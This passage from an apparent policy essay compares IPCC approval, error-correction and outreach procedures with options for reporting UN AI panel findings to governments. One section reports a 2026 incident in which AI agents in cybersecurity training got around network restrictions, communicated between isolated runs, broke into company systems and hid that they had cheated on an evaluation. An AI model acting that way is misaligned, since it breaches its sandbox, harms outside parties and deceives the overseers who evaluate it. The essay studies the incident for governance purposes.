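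When governments cannot agree on a compromise, the session can record the disagreement or delete the text. The IPCC's rules allow dissent on the record, so formally no government has a veto. In practice, governments dislike being named in the summary, and deletion is quicker when the meeting is running late. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

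Authors can make threats too. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another IPCC summary. The philosopher John Broome, one of its authors, recalls that he and his colleagues threatened to resign, and that the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative". They agreed on a text the next day.

Summaries usually grow during approval, because governments ask for clarifications and extra findings. The summary on limiting climate change grew from 31 pages to 53 during its 2022 session. The 22 extra pages would be a burden for a ministry with one AI specialist.

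### What governments gain by approving

The main argument for approval is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed word by word. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their governments had "full ownership" of the approved text's contents. De Pryck writes that approval is "undeniably" one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate. She also finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some give the authors a needed reality check.

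A second benefit of the session is that officials who negotiate climate treaties spend a week questioning the scientists and learn what terms mean before they have to argue over them. This fits Clark and colleagues' finding that assessments gain influence more through the process than through the report. Campaigners have also cited approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, a use that governments do not control.

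Most of this evidence comes from people who run or study the IPCC, and nobody has compared similar assessments with and without approval. The ozone panels show that approval isn't essential, because governments tightened the treaty after receiving reports they hadn't edited. But those governments had already agreed to act and had written the questions the panels answered. Approval may matter more where governments have made no such commitment, as with AI.

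### Who speaks, and who goes home early

Approval gives each government the same formal power, but few use it. Hughes counted the delegates at the sessions that approved the IPCC's synthesis reports, which conclude each assessment cycle. On average, 111 governments attended. Of the 177 that came to at least one session, 104 (59%) had a single delegate. One person cannot follow the full session and a contact group at the same time, or stay alert through the all-night meeting that ends most sessions.

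Small delegations also lose out when meetings overrun. The IPCC's session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025 dealt with outlines and timetables rather than a summary, but delegates reached decisions in the same way. It ran more than 30 hours over, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. Many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had left before the end, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the remaining delegates took the final decisions without them.

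A large delegation doesn't by itself give a government influence. Japan sent the largest delegations to the synthesis sessions, averaging 15 people, but spoke far less during the Sixth Assessment than India, whose synthesis delegations averaged fewer than three. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made about a third of the interventions on that assessment's three main summaries. Three Caribbean states (Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago) made 6%, twice China's share. At the synthesis session, three of the four people registered for Saint Kitts and Nevis came from the research institute Climate Analytics. A small country can evidently take a larger part by bringing outside experts, but other governments may wonder whether they are hearing the country's views or the experts'.

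The pandemic made it possible to test whether online sessions are fairer. The IPCC approved the three main summaries of the Sixth Assessment online in 2021 and 2022, but approved the synthesis report in person, as it had in the previous assessment. *Government participation in virtual negotiations* (Bayer, Crippa and colleagues, 2024) uses the synthesis sessions as a comparison to separate the effect of meeting online from the growing interest in climate change. It estimates that the online format added between one and two people to the average delegation.

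Countries with bigger delegations generally intervened more often, but the link disappeared for those furthest from European time. Vanuatu sent eight people on average, but only eight of the 106 hours of talks on the impacts summary fell between nine and five in its time zone, and it remained largely silent. The intervention counts are based on how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each country, so they miss some interventions and cannot show which ones succeeded. Time zones are still a plausible cause of the difference, since governments do not choose them.

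For an AI assessment, it would probably be best to brief delegations online at several times of day and hold any decisive meeting in person, with funding for at least two delegates from each poorer country instead of the one the IPCC's Trust Fund covers.

### The country groups that vanished in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the Fifth Assessment's summary on limiting climate change. The draft sorted countries into four groups by income and showed each group's emissions. Rich countries had emitted the most since industrialisation and still emitted the most per person. But their emissions had begun to level off, while those of upper-middle-income countries such as China were rising fast.

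Governments were then negotiating the 2015 Paris Agreement. The existing Kyoto Protocol required developed countries, but not developing ones, to cut their emissions. Sorting countries by income would have weakened that division just as negotiators were deciding whether to keep it. A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so governments deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs.

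Governments also cut a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter it summarized, said that they would accept the text only after removing almost 75% of it. He called the result "a summary by policy-makers, not a summary for them".

Accounts differ on who was responsible. *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies* (Howard, 2014) reports that David Victor, a lead author, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. Broome accused a coalition led by Saudi Arabia of trying to hide its members' contribution to rising emissions, according to *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* (King). The IPCC's (2014) official record of the session lists Saudi Arabia and twelve other governments as entering reservations about the income groups, including India, Malaysia, Egypt and Qatar but not Brazil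 or China.

The Bahamas and the Maldives are also on the list, though their emissions are so small that they had little reason to hide them. The Bahamas may have worried about income groups because its average income would place it with the rich industrial states. The Saudi delegation argued that countries can move between groups "regardless of their actual per capita emissions", according to Inter Press Service's *IPCC Climate Report Calls for “Major Institutional Change”* (2014). This criticism of the method is fair, although it also served Saudi interests. Bolivia, which also rejected the groups, complained that the report neglected non-market ways of providing money and technology to poorer countries.

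Three groups of report authors gave their views in the journal *Science* that July. Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi saw the deletions as a failure of the procedure, because a few countries had blocked findings that many scientists considered robust after years of review. They also argued that the summary had lost useful information, such as how trade affects emissions. Victor told Howard that diplomats and scientists should ideally be further apart, but that governments would never agree to it. He advised the public to look more to national assessments.

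Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx, who headed its support staff, defended the summary. In Pidcock (2014), *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, Edenhofer says that the authors had kept it consistent with the full report and that it "remains scientifically credible". He and Minx said the trouble came from the subject itself, because facts and values are hard to separate when scientists judge policies. They proposed that scientists act as mapmakers, laying out several routes to different climate goals and leaving governments to choose among them.

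Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought that complaints of government overreach were too simple. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation*, approval gives governments a measure of ownership, so shielding the summary from them would probably make it less relevant to policy. The three wanted scientists and officials to discuss sensitive choices, such as how to group countries, much earlier.

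Victor replied that earlier talks would have made no difference, and that almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the fight in Berlin. Hughes's selection of comments on the final draft suggests there were some warnings. One government asked which countries were in each income group, and others argued over past and present emissions and over the labels "developed" and "developing". She also found that governments had already clashed over the categories when they approved the report's outline. So the authors could have foreseen the dispute, but discussing it early had not settled it.

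Dubash and his colleagues were right that grouping countries is a political choice as well as a technical one, and Victor was right that a consensus rule lets any government with something to lose stop the discussion. Hai's *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* supports Victor's point with records of IPCC negotiations in which states tried to shift the panel's account of the scientific consensus toward their bargaining positions in the climate talks.

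The chapters kept the analysis behind the deleted figures, and the authors published the figures in *Science*. The deletion hurt readers who rely on the summary, including most ministers.

In an AI report, line-by-line approval would threaten the findings that rank or group countries. Governments reviewing the UN AI panel's preliminary report this way would probably have argued for hours over its figures on American and Chinese computing power. Either country could have pressed to remove them, though they are among the report's most useful facts for a government deciding whom to depend on.

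### Approving a report and then refusing to welcome it

In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC special report on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming. They had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris agreement. The United States joined the consensus but had a statement added to the minutes that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings".

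Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused. De Pryck says they feared that others would use the report to call for stronger action. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" without commenting on its contents.

The dispute undermines the claim that governments cannot disown what they have approved. All four had been free to object to any sentence in October, and none could credibly say in December that the scientists had ignored them. They still resisted the word "welcome" because it might have affected their policies.

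Approval still achieved something, as the four governments argued over a verb in a conference decision but left the summary's text as it was. The report also made the 1.5°C limit a standard subject for researchers and negotiators, which Hughes says it had not been before the Paris agreement. It is impossible to say how much of that came from approval and how much from the request in Paris.

Organisers who don't ask governments to approve the summary can still face the same problem later. If a conference that works by consensus has to welcome, endorse or even note an AI report, one government can use that decision to contest the findings. The simplest protection is to have the authors present the report and answer questions, with no decision on the agenda.

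### When governments agree on no summary at all

Several other assessments have copied the IPCC's procedure, including the UN biodiversity panel's reports and UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook*, a periodic review of the state of the environment. In 2025 governments failed to agree on a summary of the *Outlook*'s seventh edition. The United States rejected findings on climate change, fossil fuels, plastics and the loss of nature, and the scientists would not weaken them. UNEP published the full report without an approved summary.

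The scientists kept their findings, but the outcome was worse for small governments than for large ones. A large environment ministry can assign staff to read a long report and write its own summary, while a small one needs somebody else's. Anyone who adopts line-by-line approval for AI should therefore agree on a fallback in advance. If governments miss a fixed deadline, the authors would publish their own summary under their own names, with the governments' objections attached. Governments would also have less reason to stall, because the authors' wording would be published even if they blocked agreement.

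### What the American refusal to back the 2026 AI report changed

The second *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026 with the backing of some 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the European Union. The United States, whose Commerce Department had been named in the 2025 edition, did not back it. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether they disliked the contents or were simply withdrawing from international agreements. The United States had left the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization the month before.

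"Backing" meant much less here than approval does in the IPCC. A government that backed the report had nominated an expert to give technical feedback and allowed its name to be listed, but it had not agreed to any of the wording. China's backing therefore does not show that Beijing accepts the report's claims about Chinese or American models. A ministry elsewhere could still quote the report to Chinese diplomats, but it could not tell them that their government had agreed to the text.

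For the same reason, the American refusal changed little. The report came out in time for the AI summit in Delhi, and the United States could not delete anything from it. The writers still heard from the main American developers, which had reviewed the draft. Under line-by-line approval, the United States could instead have joined the negotiations and demanded changes until the deadline passed.

Because of the refusal, the government with the most power over frontier developers is not committed to the findings, and other governments cannot hold it to them. But the outcome in 2018 suggests that an American signature on an approved summary would have been only a weak commitment.

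### Four options for AI

The UN AI panel already has a procedure that amounts to formal receipt without approval. It presents its yearly report to the Global Dialogue, and no UN body approves the findings. The *International AI Safety Report* relies only on nominated advisers.

A fourth procedure, section-by-section endorsement, lies between these and line-by-line approval. The IPCC uses it for the longer version of its synthesis report. Governments consider each section as a whole, which leaves less room for bargaining over words. The version in the table below would add a rule that governments can record reservations but cannot delete sections.

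The times in the table are rough estimates, on top of whatever review of the draft the organisers hold.

| Option | Time added | Content lost | Commitment gained | Exposure to frontier-state vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line approval | 3 weeks in person, 4 online | Most, especially comparisons of countries | Highest, though governments can still resist the report later | High: under consensus, the United States or China can block a sentence or the whole summary |
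| Section-by-section acceptance, with named reservations | About 2 weeks | Little, if nobody can delete a section | Moderate, and visible for each section | Low: a frontier state can dissent in public |
| Formal receipt without approval | None | None from governments | Low | Low, unless the receiving body must agree on a decision |
| Nominated advisers only | None | Little, and hard to see from outside | Lowest | Very low: a state can only withhold its name |

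Line-by-line approval is the worst option for a yearly AI report. Eight weeks of government review, two weeks of redrafting and an approval session of one or two weeks would take up more than a quarter of the ten months between the UN panel's reports. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, so it might well use an approval session to block the summary. Frontier states could also edit the summary, and the governments with the most to gain from an independent account of frontier AI would have to trust them not to.

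A summary can lose content before publication even when nobody can veto it. Authors who expect a fight may leave out a finding, as De Pryck notes IPCC authors sometimes do. Writers who depend on advisers or companies for information may soften a sentence for the same reason, and no footnote or minutes would record it. Publishing the comments and replies is the best available check on this.

The UN panel should probably keep having governments formally receive its yearly report rather than approve the summary. But a government can then sit through the presentation, say nothing and forget the report. The panel could ask each government to state within 90 days which main findings it accepts, disputes or cannot judge, and could then publish the answers. "Cannot judge" should be a respectable answer, since a ministry with one AI specialist will often have to give it. The statements would not be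 binding, but a ministry in Ghana could see whether the US and China had disputed a finding or had not responded.

Section-by-section acceptance would suit the slower studies on subjects such as work, health and language, because a session every year or so would take up less of their schedule. Governments are willing to put reservations on the record, as thirteen did in 2014, but they are much less willing to be named in the summary itself. Naming the governments with reservations there might therefore lead some to drop weak objections, as Saudi Arabia did in Madrid.

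The organisers should count only governments that respond. About 70 states did not vote when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, and treating silence as acceptance would overstate support for the report. For the same reason, the organisers should give a government with only one official on the subject enough time to respond, and the meeting should not settle anything after the smallest delegations have left.

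## Publishing, correcting errors and checking that governments use the report

A government that disputes a published finding is sometimes right. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report gave a baseless date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. By then, India's environment ministry had been challenging the usual account of those glaciers for two months, and the IPCC's chair had ridiculed the challenge.

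### How a wrong date got into the 2007 climate report

The 2007 volume on climate impacts stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 or sooner if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Its source was a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which relied on an interview with an Indian glaciologist. No peer-reviewed study supported the date.

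The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Japan's government asked during the review how certain the statement was, but the authors left the date in. All four scientists who led the chapter worked in Asia, one of them in India, so having authors from a region does not guarantee that a chapter gets the region right. The date did not appear in the summary for policymakers, so governments never debated it line by line.

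In November 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a paper by a retired government geologist who saw no conclusive evidence that warming was making Himalayan glaciers retreat abnormally. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair and himself Indian, called the paper "voodoo science". Glaciologists then traced the sources of the IPCC's claim that the glaciers could disappear by 2035, and on 20 January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and conceded that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

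Ramesh claimed vindication, which was only half justified. The date was baseless, but the ministry's paper had not been peer-reviewed either, and glaciologists had good evidence that most of the glaciers were shrinking. India stayed in the IPCC, and a few weeks later its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, publicly expressed confidence in the panel.

### What the 2010 review changed

Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but that those who wrote the glacier passage had not taken reviewers' doubts seriously enough. Over the next year the IPCC set up an executive committee to act between sessions, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and limited future chairs to one term. It also adopted a procedure for alleged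 errors, so that the handling of a complaint no longer depends on the chair's reaction.

The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, not new findings or differences of opinion. AI assessments need the same distinction because their figures go out of date within months. At the July launch of the UN AI panel's report, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Maria Ressa said that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and that the report's numbers ran only through May. A higher score published since then would call for an update but would not make the panel's figure an error.

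The review also led the IPCC to tighten its rules on "grey literature", meaning reports that have not gone through peer review. Pearce and Mahony warn that stricter rules can exclude knowledge from places that accredited scientists have yet to reach. For AI, they would also exclude much of what is known about the newest models, because companies publish that information on their own websites. An AI panel can't avoid such sources, but it can trace each important claim back to whoever first made it. Tracing the 2035 date this way would have led the IPCC to a magazine interview.

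Assessments can also err by leaving things out, and readers rarely file complaints about omissions. Pearce and Mahony describe new model results, available for the same 2007 report, that suggested much faster sea-level rise. The headline estimates excluded these results because scientists could not agree on whether they were reliable, which made the estimates far more conservative. A planner building a sea wall might still have wanted to know about the higher figures.

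The UN AI panel may have a similar problem. Ressa called its July findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on them. Yoshua Bengio said in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) that members could have recorded a dissent at the end of the report, but none did. Unanimity after about six weeks of writing could mean the members agreed, or that they dropped whatever they disagreed about. A short list of the claims they discussed and left out would help readers tell which.

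### Whether a national assessment competes with the international one

India had launched the Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment, a group of about 120 research institutions, in October 2009, before the glacier dispute became public. After the IPCC's admission, Ramesh said the network meant India would no longer have to depend on the IPCC alone. In 2010 the network published an inventory of India's greenhouse gas emissions and assessed how climate change was likely to affect farming, water, health and natural ecosystems in the 2030s in four regions, including the Himalayas.

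The network did not become a rival to the IPCC. Its projections came from a British regional climate model run in India and showed changes in the same direction as the IPCC's. Officials in Delhi could now get much the same warning from Indian scientists, with detail about the Western Ghats and the north-east that no global report would provide. But the environment ministry that ran the network also negotiated on climate, so foreign readers had reason to doubt the network's independence. Nobody seems to have measured whether Indian officials trusted the IPCC more afterwards.

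A national assessment is most likely to support an international one when both publish their methods and readers can see why their figures differ. The two compete when a ministry treats the national assessment as the final word, or when the international authors dismiss it without reading it. The ministry's glacier paper was weak, but a careful reply would have led someone to recheck the IPCC's own sources two months earlier.

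Some regions already have work they could build on for their own AI assessments. The delegate for the Caribbean Community told the General Assembly in June that a regional task force had published an interim report on AI policy in December 2025. The UN panel could list such reports, cite them where their evidence is sound and explain any disagreement with them.

### The September brief on the Hugging Face incident

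The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events it describes. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. The agents also broke into some systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself, and tried to conceal that they had cheated in an evaluation. They took each step without a person telling them to.

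The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the American evaluation group METR and wider research. It concluded that greater capability can help a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, find loopholes and hide what it is doing. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that had occurred together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

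The panel was careful not to overstate this evidence. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, though it reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems. It also noted that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason for a ministry in Ghana to want such a brief. The suggestion that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security" is more political, since at the UN the phrase recalls the Security Council.

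Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected to the choice of case, the framing, the remedies and the panel's opacity. They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, taking harmful shortcuts because the company gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. They also criticised the panel for treating the agents' written traces as evidence of motive, as in its claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group.

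The complaint about motive is fair, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught the wording. The complaint about framing is weaker, although the panel's press release did call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and poor security does not explain why agents hid their cheating. Both accounts can be true, but they point to different remedies. The critics want to hold companies liable, while the panel raised difficulties such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. Liability may appeal to governments outside the frontier states, which have no say over how OpenAI trains its agents but can write rules for companies that sell to their citizens.

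Faster publication therefore lost the panel some credibility through wording problems that editing can fix. A slower review would not have settled the dispute over why the panel chose this case, or removed its dependence on the companies and METR. On balance, the early release seems justified because governments were already making decisions about AI agents.

The panel has promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, but the page gives no date for a reviewed text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed publishing urgent reports first as preliminary drafts, then in final form after consulting a wider expert committee. Publishing the reviewed text within 60 days, with a list of what changed and why, would let a doubtful government see whether criticism had any effect. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the panel might set up a way to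 consult experts and stakeholders outside its membership, and the next brief would be a good place to try it.

### How governments received the July report

Governments set out their expectations on 19 June, before seeing the report. India's delegate wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and give opportunities as much attention as risks. Brazil called the UN the most legitimate forum for AI and welcomed a Brazilian expert's appointment to the panel. The European Union asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given its members' ties to technology companies and national institutes. Ressa replied that members make continuing disclosures and that the panel limits who can see its documents. But the openness she described was "among the panel", which does not let an outside government check anything.

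At the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, Uruguay spoke for the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. It said the report "confirms, through scientific evidence, many of the concerns" that developing countries had raised (Group of 77, 2026). Uruguay cited the findings that computing power, data, models and expertise are highly concentrated, and that AI could reinforce inequality without sustained investment. It also called the panel an independent scientific foundation for the group's work.

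The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, likewise called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned of dependence on foreign systems, some trained on developing countries' own data.

The G77 received the report warmly, and it matters that a bloc including India, Brazil and China called the panel independent. But a report that only confirms what a government already thought has not persuaded it. The G77's statement did not mention the panel's findings about deceptive models or the lack of any guarantee that AI will follow instructions, which are the findings on which the panel would have had to change minds.

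China used the occasion to present its own policy. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, reports remarks by Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. According to the article, he said that the Global South is weak in evaluating AI, auditing its safety and setting standards, and that China is helping developing countries build these skills through the UN. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and Xinhua may have blended his remarks with its own line. A ministry that worries about the frontier states' influence would still notice the mention of China's work. The panel could ask members who present its findings not to discuss their own governments' programmes in the same talk.

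The Dialogue produces little else that could help measure whether governments use the report. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, which reduces its political weight. Readers can't tell from such a summary which governments accepted a finding.

### Who is missing from the definition of AI

The sharpest criticism of the July report's content was of its definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with three earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored the reference to design. The panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned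 neither designers nor objectives.

Salvaggio thinks this steers policymakers toward what machines do and away from the people who build them. His concern has some support, since the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Governments can reuse a definition written elsewhere, as the EU did with most of the OECD's. But laws usually assign responsibility in separate clauses, and the AI Act has its own definitions of the companies that provide and deploy AI. A government that copied only the panel's definition would have a gap in its law about who is responsible.

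There seems to have been no direct reply. Bengio had told reporters on 1 July that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The September brief went further, with a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues found that the rest of the brief did not reflect the note. The simplest fix would be to add to the 2027 report's definition that people and companies design, train and deploy these systems.

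### Translation, briefings and money

The UN sent the July report to every government on the day it came out. The panel's website is available in the UN's six official languages, which do not include Portuguese, the working language of government in Angola and Mozambique. Other UN offices have helped to spread the panel's work. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026) reposted the September press release with a French version, and UN India's *AI explained* turned the July findings into questions and answers. These materials are useful for distributing the findings, but officials can't use them to ask questions of their own.

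Translation alone does not make a report clear. Pearce and Mahony report that readers, especially non-scientists, often misunderstand the IPCC's fixed terms for likelihood and confidence. Terms such as "misalignment" and "loss of control" may have no settled equivalent in many languages. A glossary checked by AI researchers who speak the target language would cost little and could be reused in every later report.

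The General Assembly can hear from the panel up to twice a year, but the format suits statements better than discussion. In June each country had three minutes to speak and each group had five, and the co-chairs answered speakers in batches. The Group of 77 (2026) had asked in April for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Dialogue. Regional meetings are cheaper to reach, and the officials who write AI policy are more likely to attend them. For example, a panel member could spend an afternoon answering questions at the Caribbean forum on AI planned for Trinidad and Tobago in late July.

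Most of the money for capacity has yet to be provided. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General, António Guterres, promised to present proposals "soon". The G77 wants voluntary financing to begin, but this would be less predictable than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries pay agreed shares. Most of what the G77 wants, such as infrastructure and skills, would cost far more than an assessment's budget. An assessment could afford a few hundred small grants for ministries to check one finding each against local data, which would also produce evidence for the next report.

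### Four checks on whether anyone was persuaded

Influence is often slow and indirect, so these checks will miss some of it. They are still better than counting downloads or compliments.

| Check | Example | What would not count |
|---|---|---|
| A national law or strategy uses the assessment's content | The EU's AI Act took over most of the OECD's 2023 definition of AI, so a reader can trace the borrowed wording | A mention in a preamble that changes nothing in the law |
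| A government pays for its own follow-up study | India's 2010 assessment of climate effects in four regions | A ministry reposting the press release |
| A government sends a question back | Governments asked the IPCC in 2015 to study 1.5°C of warming | Thanks, or a request for more meetings |
| A government changes its position in talks | The G77 asked in June whether the AI panel would make recommendations, and in July left political direction to governments | A statement that the report confirms an existing view |

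The examples vary in strength. The OECD's definition shows only how to trace wording, since it was not an assessment. The G77's change concerned the panel's role, not any risk from AI, and came after Bengio had explained that the panel makes no recommendations.

National AI strategies are a good first place to look for evidence that governments use the report. According to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), fewer than a third of developing countries have one, so many governments may write their first in the next few years. A researcher could compare drafts from before and after a briefing and ask the officials which passages they changed and why.

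The June statements provide a baseline for judging whether governments have changed position. If India's delegate in New York next May cites a finding about unreliable safeguards and asks for help testing models in Hindi, that would be some sign of persuasion. A call for fair access to computing power would not be, because India already wanted it. Even a real change could come from an election, a scandal or a trade deal, so someone would have to ask officials what moved them, preferably a university with no stake in the answer.

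Because the panel's members cannot brief every region at once, they could also draw lots for the order and compare how much governments use the report in regions briefed early and in those still waiting. With so few regions the comparison would be rough, and drawing lots among individual ministries would make it better. This would take almost no extra work beyond the briefings.
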